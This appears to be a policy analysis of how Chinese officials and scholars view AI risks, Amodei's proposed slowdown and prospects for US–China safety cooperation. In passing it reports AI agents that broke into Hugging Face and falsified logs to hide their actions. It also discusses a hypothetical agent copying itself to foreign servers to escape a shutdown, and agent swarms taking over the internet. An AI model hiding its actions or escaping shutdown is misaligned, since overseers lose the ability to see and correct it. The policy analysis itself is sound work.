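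Chen's job as a minister dealing with subversion and espionage partly explains why he sees AI as a tool in the hands of enemies. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) reports that in April he listed six threats to China in general: foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. In another article for the CAC's magazine, he called internet rumours the most prevalent hazard online, according to Liu Zhen's *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure*.

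So his order should not be read as the Politburo's ranking. Xi gave more attention to control in his Shanghai speech two months earlier. A Xinhua commentary quotes him calling for timely improvements to the measures that prevent loss of control. It also quotes him comparing AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, which he wanted to run both fast and steadily. In 2023 China's UN ambassador had compared AI to a runaway wild horse. The official comparison is now to a tamer horse, although warnings about control have become more frequent.

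Chen's remedies are mostly domestic. He wants better coordination between ministries, a platform for supervising AI security, stricter security reviews, new laws and more research on Chinese chips and software. Internationally, he opposes "hegemonism", Beijing's usual word for American dominance, and asks for fair and open rules. He doesn't ask Washington for help with any of the six risks in these proposals, which is unsurprising, since he suspects foreign governments or "hostile forces" of causing most of the first four.

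### Disorder before extinction

In *China is scared of AI* (2026), a New York Times essay, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Chinese policymakers fear political and social disorder more than the end of humanity. His argument explains why a list like Chen's looks so different from an American one. Policymakers don't want AI to make deepfakes of leaders or contradict the Party line on Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. They also worry about psychological dependence on chatbots, harm to children, and unrest that could grow into a mass movement against the Party.

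The Party's history helps explain this order of priorities. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes the official idea of "managing society" (*shehui guanli*), which treats society as inherently unstable and in need of constant monitoring to prevent chaos (*luan*). Chinese leaders learned from the Soviet collapse and the protests of 1989 to look for grievances early. Technology that lets anyone fake a convincing video fits their fear of chaos much more closely than the prospect of killer robots does.

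Chan gives a more technical explanation for the lack of fear about extinction. American companies are trying hard to achieve recursive self-improvement, and many of their leaders think AI may soon speed up its own development beyond human control. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and have progressed more slowly, so they believe this point is a long way off. Chan thinks policymakers "seem to share that outlook", which would explain why they concentrate on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy.

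Other evidence supports him. According to issue 24 of the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could lead to loss of control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and added that Chinese developers might need to speed up.

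This reasoning explains why officials might be calm about China's own laboratories, but not about American ones. If self-improving AI gets out of control in California, China's shortage of chips won't protect it. A Chinese official who thinks Chinese laboratories are years from building such AI, but believes American executives who say they are close, should be more worried about the United States and keener to know what its companies are doing. To be calm about American laboratories as well, officials must also think that the Americans are exaggerating or that China could keep out any AI that escaped.

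Chan's claim about what Chinese people don't say should also be treated cautiously. In *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (2026), Yaqiu Wang attributes the quiet Chinese debate to "control, not consent". If people can't safely criticize a technology that the leadership promotes, their silence is weak evidence of what they fear. This applies more to ordinary citizens and company founders than to Politburo members, who decide what others may say, but it makes the overall mood in China hard to judge from outside.

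### Two risks that are rising in Beijing

Chan sees "some, limited signs" that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, and he picks out cybersecurity and runaway AI.

Chinese officials' concern about cybersecurity began with OpenClaw, a consumer agent that automates tasks on a computer. Many Chinese users downloaded it, and officials quickly warned that such tools could leak data and let hackers in. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April added to the concern. Chan considers Chen's naming of American models a rare warning from the head of China's main security agency. A US security company also used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, the messaging platform with 1.4 billion monthly users. The company didn't release it, but the Chinese government had good reason to pay attention because it runs much of daily life through WeChat.

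Xi mentioned loss of control over AI in July, the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face, which Chinese state media covered widely. Chan adds that a senior cybersecurity official at the CAC has since warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American incidents. The official was probably Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, who named five AI risks at a press conference on 1 September, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

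If so, two parts of the Chinese state published lists of AI risks within two weeks of each other, and loss of control was a theme of the regulator's list but not of the spy chief's. American negotiators could therefore get a different impression of Chinese fears depending on which agency their counterparts came from.

In Chinese officials' accounts, both rising risks first appeared in American systems. That makes it easier for Beijing to take them seriously without admitting any fault in Chinese models, and gives it a practical reason to want information from Washington. But so far this shows only that officials are paying attention, and an official can be alarmed by a break-in at an American company without believing that AI threatens humanity's survival.

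In late November, The New York Times published an opinion article predicting that China would panic over AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* dismissed the article as fiction and described the Chinese debate as "clear-eyed". Its evidence included China's "robust measures" for AI safety, so even the nationalistic press wants readers to think that the government has the dangers under control.

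### Could the state just pull the plug?

Another reason for Chinese calm is confidence in the state. Lily Kuo of The New York Times reported from Beijing in late September on why many Chinese people doubt warnings of catastrophe. In her report, reprinted by The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), she writes that if an AI system went rogue, the response could be simple: "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout" and round up those responsible.

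World Journal's Chinese summary of the report says many people find it almost unthinkable that the Party could lose control of a technology, because they saw officials seal off whole cities and track hundreds of millions of residents during the pandemic. Afra Wang, a technology writer in Silicon Valley, told Kuo that the authorities could cut off a city's electricity immediately or take away people's phones, according to Minval Politika's Russian summary. Wang asked how anyone could persuade a party with that much power over people to fear something that exists inside a computer.

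Kuo's other sources gave different reasons. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua University, said people in the industry think AI is still at a very early stage and concentrate on capabilities and innovation. Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at the consultancy Concordia AI, offered a cultural explanation, which Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026) also reports. In this account, Chinese thought stresses the "unity of heaven and humanity", in which people and everything they make belong to nature. AI therefore looks like something to live alongside, and the Western story of a creature turning on its maker seems foreign.

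The cultural explanation is the weakest of these, because several prominent Chinese scientists who grew up with the same philosophy have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Confidence in the state is a better explanation because it rests on what people have seen the government do. However, none of the people named in these summaries speaks for the government, so their remarks are evidence of the mood around the leadership and only indirect evidence of the leaders' own views.

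Cutting the power would stop an AI agent only if officials noticed that something was wrong and found the machines involved, and only if those machines were in China. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to hide what they had done, and similar tampering would slow officials down. The machines' location may be a harder problem. If an agent copied itself to rented servers in Virginia or Frankfurt, cutting the power in Shanghai would not stop that copy. Beijing could disconnect China from the foreign internet, but it would need the American or German authorities to shut down the servers.

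A shutdown also does more damage as AI spreads. According to Chen's essay, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on AI agents, a blackout large enough to stop one dangerous system could do more harm than the system itself, and officials might hesitate for critical hours.

Even the pandemic is an awkward precedent for relying on a shutdown. The Chinese government locked down cities for nearly three years, but a more contagious variant spread anyway, and the government dropped the policy at the end of 2022. Xi doesn't seem to rely only on being able to switch AI off. In Shanghai he asked for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and a government would need most of these before it knew what to switch off.

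### What companies must test, and what they may skip

China's AI rules are strict, and strictest about what chatbots say to the public. Most new public-facing models must register with the government and pass a series of tests before release. Developers must label AI-generated content, and they face limits on how humanlike a chatbot can be. These limits now include a ban on AI companions for children, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The rules closely match the worries Chan describes, from deepfakes to psychological dependence.

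The government has also made some preparations for larger accidents. Its 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, which suggests that planners have in mind something more serious than a chatbot insulting a leader. Chinese emergency law covers prevention and early detection as well as response, so the plan gives officials a reason to look for dangerous systems before an accident happens. But listing AI incidents in the plan doesn't oblige companies to test for them.

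Chinese law does not require tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to World Journal's summary of Kuo's report. A company could therefore have to prove that its model handles questions about Taiwan correctly, but not have to check whether it gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus.

Testing for such dangers exists, but it is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a new version of its safety benchmark that covers risks from frontier models, according to issue 26 of AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT then invited companies to register their models for assessment in June and July, with certificates and published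 results to follow. A certificate is a modest incentive to take part.

According to Issue 24 of AI Safety in China, the state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low also tested coding models for misuse in cyberattacks and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards.

Only five of China's ten leading AI companies published safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to a Concordia AI count reported by World Journal. The other five may have run tests and kept the results private, but outsiders can't check private tests, including an American government that wants to know whether Chinese models are safe.

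American companies are more open on average, but nationality does not fully explain the difference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, gave the top three places to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three companies it failed were DeepSeek from China, xAI from the United States and Mistral from France.

Chinese regulators could fairly easily add tests on pathogens or on resistance to shutdown. They already make developers test for political content, and they can block a model that fails. The new tests would need specialists and some secrecy, but no new kind of power. Since regulators haven't added them, catastrophic misuse has probably been a lower priority for them than political content.

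That may be changing. According to AI Safety in China, a standards report on AI agents deals mainly with practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use, but also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The report suggests eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. If the CAC required agents to meet such standards before release, that would show concern about loss of control much more strongly than more speeches would.

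### Which risks would need American help?

Not every serious risk requires American help, and Chinese leaders may need help they haven't asked for, so the table treats these points separately for five risks. The second column gives a judgment about what China could do, and the other two record what Chinese officials have said or agreed to in public.

| Risk | Can China handle it alone? | Do officials say it crosses borders? | Have they sought American cooperation? |
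|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and dissent | Largely, through censorship and labelling at home | Yes, they blame "hostile forces" and foreign interference | No known request |
| Cyberattack | Partly; it can repair its own systems but not stop attackers abroad | Yes | In general terms, through Xi's appeal to prevent "misuse and abuse" |
| Biological misuse | No; a disease released elsewhere could reach China | Only in general terms, as terrorist misuse of AI | No specific request known |
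| Runaway agents | Partly; it can shut down machines in China but not copies abroad | Yes, they cite American incidents | Yes, through the incident channel |
| Nuclear command | It can keep people in charge of its own weapons only | Yes, in the 2024 statement with the United States | Yes, in that statement; no later request known |

China most clearly needs American help with runaway agents. It mostly needs timely information about escaped American models, which the incident channel is meant to provide.

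Cooperation against cyberattacks is harder because China sees the United States as a likely attacker as well as a fellow victim. Chan writes that China is very worried about American AI making cyber weapons more powerful, and that Americans fear the same of China. Neither government will reveal its best methods to the other. They could still work together against criminals, and a recent Global Times opinion article, *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, proposes starting with model safety testing and cybercrime. The article isn't a government proposal, but it suggests that the Party press considers both subjects acceptable.

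Chen's essay ranks deepfakes and dissent first, but they are the least promising subject for cooperation. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023 opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. Its Chinese text addresses this to all countries, but Chinese officials would need American agreement on what counts as manipulation. Beijing might see an exile's satirical video of Xi as an attack on political security, while American law would protect it as speech. The two countries might agree on a technical mark for AI-generated videos, since that doesn't require agreement on which videos people may watch.

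On nuclear command, China seeks American restraint more than American help. It can keep a person in charge of its own missiles without assistance, but would like assurance that the United States does the same. The United States promised this in the 2024 statement.

The gap between the danger and what officials have asked for is widest for biological misuse. The 2023 Initiative calls on countries to work together against terrorists' misuse of AI, which could include misuse involving biological weapons. But AI Safety in China notes that China's official white paper on arms control did not address AI and biological weapons, and mentioned only the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses.

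Chinese officials may think the threat of bioterrorists using AI is remote, or may prefer to handle it through existing health and weapons bodies. They may also see cooperation as a trap, because the most obvious American request would be that China stop publishing the weights of models that could help a bioterrorist.

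## Why did Beijing reject calls to slow AI development?

Chinese officials have accepted talks with the United States and some joint work on risks, but have not supported a joint slowdown in AI development. In September 2026 the head of an American AI company called for a slowdown and for measures to keep China behind while it lasted. Chinese officials and state media mostly attacked the measures against China, and some of their objections would not apply to a slowdown on other terms.

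### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, as AI systems helped to build their successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how badly AI systems could behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies continue working on new models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators checking that they had.

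His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For China, Amodei set out four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

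Beijing cared most about what would happen before any such agreement. Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, so he wanted a bigger lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation. He wrote that these measures, if governments and companies carried them out well, would set China back enough to "widen America's lead significantly" within three to five years. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), which carries interviews from Global Times, quotes the passage.

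*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

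### How Chinese officials and state media replied

Global Times was the first to reply, in a 13 September editorial that called the Anthropic CEO's essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. The editorial added that leaving China out would increase the "risks of loss of control", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

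The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", The Korea Times reported in *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). CBS News's translation has "narratives of threat" instead of "fearmongering". That fits the question better, because according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), the journalist had asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger US security. In the remarks these outlets published, Guo objected to how Amodei portrayed China but didn't discuss how fast AI should advance. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the Chinese government has nonetheless rejected calls to slow down, which it sees as an American attempt to assert "technological dominance".

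It is less clear whether the commerce ministry also answered Amodei. Stan reports that the ministry called his essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". The Korea Times connects the ministry's remarks that week to the distillation charges three US agencies had made a few days earlier. The ministry may have commented on both, but it had more reason to answer the US government than a businessman's essay.

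Also on 14 September, China Daily published an editorial calling the three executives' statements a "coordinated play". The newspaper accused the executives of wanting to slow China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited, according to extracts in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Global Times published two longer articles on 16 and 18 September, which relied mainly on analysts.

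On the same Monday that state media attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown, TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, released a framework warning of recursive self-improvement. The committee's specialists shared one of Amodei's main worries. They wrote that the possibility of AI developing too fast for people to control demanded "attention and vigilance", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

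### Is it containment to slow down and stay ahead?

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation while proposing to restrict China's chips, computing power and models. CBS News quotes Amodei as saying that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", which supports the charge that he wanted to hold China back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power.

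Amodei replies that the American lead makes a slowdown possible. If American companies were seven months ahead and spent a year on extra safety work, Chinese companies could overtake them with systems that might be less safe. He told CBS News on 13 September that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. He also argued that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that even if those projects succeeded, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

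The essay explains why an American might want a larger lead before slowing down, but it gives Beijing little reason to help. Chinese leaders would have to accept slower growth and a weaker military position in return for American promises to use the extra time well. According to The New Indian Express, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

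A larger American lead could also make the world more dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need strong AI for their defence but warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report's warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Amodei's argument therefore works only if the lead is big enough to allow safety work but not so big that China feels forced to act, and nobody knows how big that lead would be.

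Chinese critics also questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open-source models and would benefit from restrictions on Chinese companies. Xiao does not dismiss the danger, and had earlier called for US–China trust to address existential risks. Global Times noted that the essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion on the stock market.

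Some Americans made the same charge. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that the plan would help established companies by burdening newcomers with regulation. But a proposal can be right even if a company profits from it, and the profit motive doesn't explain everything. The New Indian Express points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which would be odd if the company had captured the government.

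On 16 September the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that "no company will actually slow down", a prediction that has already proved partly wrong. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models and barred any new model from helping to build its successors for 14 days. Ma was more accurate about the industry as a whole, since Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

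### Does the follower lose more?

Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the American companies wanted to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University said that large established companies can absorb the cost of outside audits and stricter tests more easily than smaller ones trying to catch up.

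The argument depends on what the rules limit. If both countries had to stop where they were, or advance at the same rate, the United States would stay ahead. But if the rules set a ceiling that American companies had already reached, Chinese companies could keep working until they caught up. A country that is behind might therefore welcome such a ceiling, even though it should oppose a freeze.

A small example shows how much the terms matter. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not follow American work so closely. Suppose the gap is seven months today, and that two years from now the United States gains one point and China loses one point for each month China is still behind. Because of the risk of an AI disaster, each country also loses three points if both race, two if only one races, and one if both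 slow down.

Suppose also that Beijing expects the gap to shrink to four months if both countries race, shrink to one month if only the United States slows down, and grow to 12 months if only China does. The scores and these three forecasts are invented.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows down | Depends on the terms | US −1, China −3 |
| US races | US 10, China −14 | US 1, China −7 |

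If both countries race, for example, the United States gains four points for its lead and loses three for the danger, for a total of 1. China loses four for the US lead and three for the danger, for a total of −7. There are three ways to fill in the remaining cell, where both slow down.

| Terms on which both slow down | Gap after two years | US score | China's score | Does China prefer this to both racing (−7)? |
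|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, with each country stopping where it is | 7 months | 6 | −8 | No |
| Slowdown with chip controls and no distillation | 13 months | 12 | −14 | No |
| Slowdown with equal access to chips | 3 months | 2 | −4 | Yes |

Alex Capri's comparison to a prisoner's dilemma fits the last deal. Both countries do better under it than in a race, but either could do better still by racing while the other slowed down. Inspections could help by showing each country that the other isn't cheating. But they would not make the freeze or the slowdown with chip controls acceptable to China, because on these numbers it would rather race even if it trusted the United States completely. The United States benefits most from the deal that China likes least.

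China's answer also depends on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. If every loss from danger were twice as large, China would score −9 from a freeze and −10 from a race, so it would accept the freeze. It would accept the slowdown with chip controls only if the losses were five times as large, in which case it would score −18 from the slowdown and −19 from a race.

A more formal model supports the same conclusion. The New Indian Express describes a paper from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute about a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of its four scenarios, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it, which is the situation Amodei fears. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply doesn't make it stop. Chip controls could still give American companies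 more time without China's consent, but if the model is right, they would not lead China to slow down, though convincing evidence of the danger might.

Beijing's choice also depends on how it expects the race to go, since each country tends to want a freeze when it expects to lose ground. If Beijing expected American companies to use AI to speed up their own research and pull ten months ahead, China would score −13 from a race and −8 from a freeze, so it would prefer the freeze. But the United States would score 7 from the race and 6 from the freeze, so it would refuse. If both countries also thought the danger was twice as large, both would accept a freeze.

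### Who would write the rules?

China Daily compared the three companies' plan to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces "the guest list". It added that a global framework for AI safety is "not quite global" if it leaves China out.

The second remark is unfair to Amodei's final aim, because he tries to include China in his third step. He wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". The complaint about the club is fairer, because in the second step democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and China might then be invited to join a system that others had designed. Amodei said the steps could overlap, so Washington could consult Beijing from the start, but he proposed no role for China in writing the standards for democracies.

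China founded its own AI cooperation body, WAICO, without the United States. WAICO mainly helps other countries use AI, whereas limits on the most advanced systems would need both China and the United States. Still, Beijing can hardly object in principle to starting with willing partners.

Even if China had helped to write the rules, someone would have to check that both countries obeyed them. Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement was SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. The same problem shaped the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

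Amodei's evaluators could see much more because they would work inside the companies. A treaty with China, however, would require both Beijing and Washington to let foreigners or a trusted international team into their best laboratories. Chinese companies would have the same reason to refuse inspectors as to refuse American safety tests, since the findings could lead to new export controls. This obstacle to inspections is harder to fix than China's absence from the drafting.

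### Is development too important to slow down?

Chinese officials also treat AI development as a national need, regardless of the race with the United States. The science minister Yin Hejun called development China's greatest source of security, and China's 2023 Initiative said that every country has an equal right to develop AI. Asked about Amodei, Guo said that all parties should promote AI's "open and inclusive development". From this point of view, a slowdown would delay useful technology for factories, hospitals and schools because Americans are worried about a danger that may never arise.

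China could develop a great deal with the AI it already has, which weakens this argument. The blog Continuations argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so racing to build better ones requires ever more investment for shrinking returns. It adds that a slower pace would give China time to build up demand at home and depend less on exports. Amodei also expected progress to "still seem fast" under his plan.

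Some of AI's benefits may require stronger models than today's. Amodei himself hopes AI will cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and many people could die if those cures were delayed by even a year. Chinese leaders may also doubt that they can pursue useful applications without racing to build the best model, since better models attract customers and strengthen the armed forces.

China's need for development is a stronger argument against chip controls than against a slowdown. Companies need chips both to train new models and to run existing ones for millions of customers. Chinese hospitals could keep adopting AI if both countries delayed their next big training runs but China could still buy all the chips it wanted. If the United States cut off the chips, hospitals might have trouble running even today's models. Amodei's plan combined chip controls with a slowdown, so Chinese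 critics could cite the harm from the controls as an argument against any slowdown.

### Washington did not want a slowdown either

President Trump rejected the idea before Guo spoke. On Sunday 13 September he said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", NDTV reported. The next day he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. On Tuesday House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

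The US government therefore never made an offer for Chinese leaders to refuse. If Xi had accepted Amodei's plan, he would have had no partner in the White House. The companies were also unsure of each other. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*).

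The experts quoted by Qi treated this American disagreement as superficial. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade said that both the technology companies and the politicians saw AI as the key to American hegemony. He was right that both wanted to stay ahead of China. But if calls to slow down and refusals to do so both count as proof that Americans want to contain China, Beijing cannot use that charge to judge which policy would suit it better. The table suggests that the difference could be large.

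Some Americans who want a slowdown think Amodei has the order wrong. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than the American lead could provide. A pause would require some sacrifice from the United States, so Beijing would have more reason to believe it than another essay. If the negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, Lifland would still try to slow China down, which Chinese critics would no doubt also call containment.

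The China Daily editorial supported other kinds of cooperation. It argued that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes shared risks harder to manage, and that "China and the US should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone". It called the planned dialogue on AI safety an opportunity for "practical engagement". Less than two weeks later, the two governments announced the incident channel.

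## What do Chinese researchers and policy advisers say about working with the United States?

Chinese specialists who write about AI and the United States mostly want the two countries to work together on particular dangers, such as AI agents that escape control or AI in nuclear command. They disagree about how serious these dangers are and whether anyone should slow AI development. Foreign-policy scholars tend to worry about a crisis between the two governments, while some leading scientists worry about AI itself. Other advisers, and some company leaders, think China's main task is to keep developing. Many of these people advise the government, but none can make commitments on its behalf.

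### Narrow cooperation, on equal terms

The foreign-policy scholars published most of their proposals around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when the agenda for the new dialogue was not yet settled. An issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, summarizes several of these proposals.

| Who | Position | What they propose | What they reject or doubt |
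|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian | Deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, shared terms, an incident line | A "sweeping cooperation framework", which she calls "unrealistic" |
| Sun Chenghao | Fellow at CISS | Wider and more detailed versions of the 2024 nuclear statement; talks on shared civilian risks | A total ban on AI in nuclear command; a rush into military technical cooperation |
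| Cai Cuihong | Professor at Fudan University and deputy director of its AI governance centre | Two-way exchanges on incidents, testing methods and deepfakes | Standards that one country sets alone; intrusive audits of models |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | State foreign-policy institute | US–China leadership towards a global framework | Nothing specific reported |
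| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister who leads CISS | Cooperation on catastrophic risks despite the rivalry | The idea that open-source models are more dangerous than closed ones |

Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. A quick message through an incident line could prevent them from confusing the two, and the two governments would need only enough trust to believe the message. Xiao therefore thinks the two countries can cooperate on safety, despite calling a broad framework unrealistic.

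She also criticizes Washington for treating AI mainly as a race, and calls for "a shift in mindset". But she doesn't make ending export controls a condition for talks, so American officials could accept most of her proposals without changing their trade policy.

*How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) proposes building on the 2024 statement that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sun suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and then extending it to other strategic weapons. There is no agreement on which weapons would count, so he would start by discussing that question in unofficial dialogue.

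Sun also wants the two countries to examine nuclear systems and conflict scenarios step by step and identify where AI adds danger. They might decide, for example, that AI may sort satellite images but may not recommend a launch. He thinks a total ban would be unrealistic and that AI could also bring benefits, so the red lines would have to separate permitted from prohibited uses within the nuclear command system. Compliance would be hard to check because a foreign government can't see which program sorted an image, and Sun acknowledges that verification and mistrust are serious obstacles.

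Cai gives the most exact terms for cooperation, setting three conditions in the *China Daily* article *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026). Cooperation should be reciprocal, so that one country doesn't write the standards while the other submits to inspection. It should have boundaries, so that governments can discuss cyberattacks or loss of control without using "AI security" as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of scientists. And it should be open to other countries, especially developing ones, through the UN and groups such as BRICS.

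Cai would accept compatible formats for test results, a shared vocabulary and exchanges on testing methods. She would not accept treating one country's results as a world standard, or using safety evaluation as "a pretext for intrusive audits" of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters. Her conditions suit the incident channel well, but they would make binding limits difficult, because a shared test format can't show whether either government is secretly training a larger model. The word "pretext" may leave room for inspections that both countries accept, but Cai doesn't describe any.

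CICIR's essay of 13 May gave the United States the largest role. It argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards an effective framework. It cited Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence of rapid progress and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social harm. This comes close to saying that advanced AI requires US–China cooperation. Sun similarly claims that no framework can work without both countries, but adds that he doesn't want a "G2", in which the two run the world's affairs together. That disclaimer matters in Beijing because official policy gives the UN the main role.

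Some of these scholars had asked for talks before the two presidents agreed to them. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for the official dialogue to resume, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Their requests show that the idea was acceptable in Beijing before Trump arrived, but we can't tell from the timing alone whether they persuaded anyone.

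Fu, Xiao and Sun all belong to one centre, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it separately. But a more sceptical essay on the Tsinghua CISS website calls it "a new form of power" to be able to turn one's own definition of risk into an unquestioned "scientific consensus". Cai's demand for reciprocity reflects a similar concern, that if American experts decide what counts as an unacceptable risk, they may also decide which Chinese models are unacceptable.

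### Scientists who fear AI itself

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that creating the first superintelligence "might not require international cooperation", but that making it safe for all humanity would. He was speaking to Peng Fei, a *People's Daily* commentator, in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* on 12 February 2026.

Zeng accepts the shared-risk claim but doubts that China needs foreign help to build the technology. The excerpts don't explain why, but the reasoning is probably that one country could build a superintelligence alone, while everyone else would have to live with its mistakes. A careful laboratory in Beijing would gain little if a careless one elsewhere finished first.

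He also thinks today's safety methods won't be enough. Developers commonly train models using people's ratings of the models' answers, and Zeng expects this to fail with a superintelligence. He hopes AI will develop moral intuition and empathy of its own, though this is more a hope than a method. In the meantime, he said, it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation. He doesn't mention the United States, but he wants an international institution to coordinate safety and says that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development.

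Zeng has some official standing. He sits on a national committee that advises on AI governance, and he directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. The state newspaper noted that his views were not necessarily its own, but it still published his case for slowing down. Seven months later, it attacked an American's case for slowing down. Zeng, however, had not proposed chip controls or a larger American lead.

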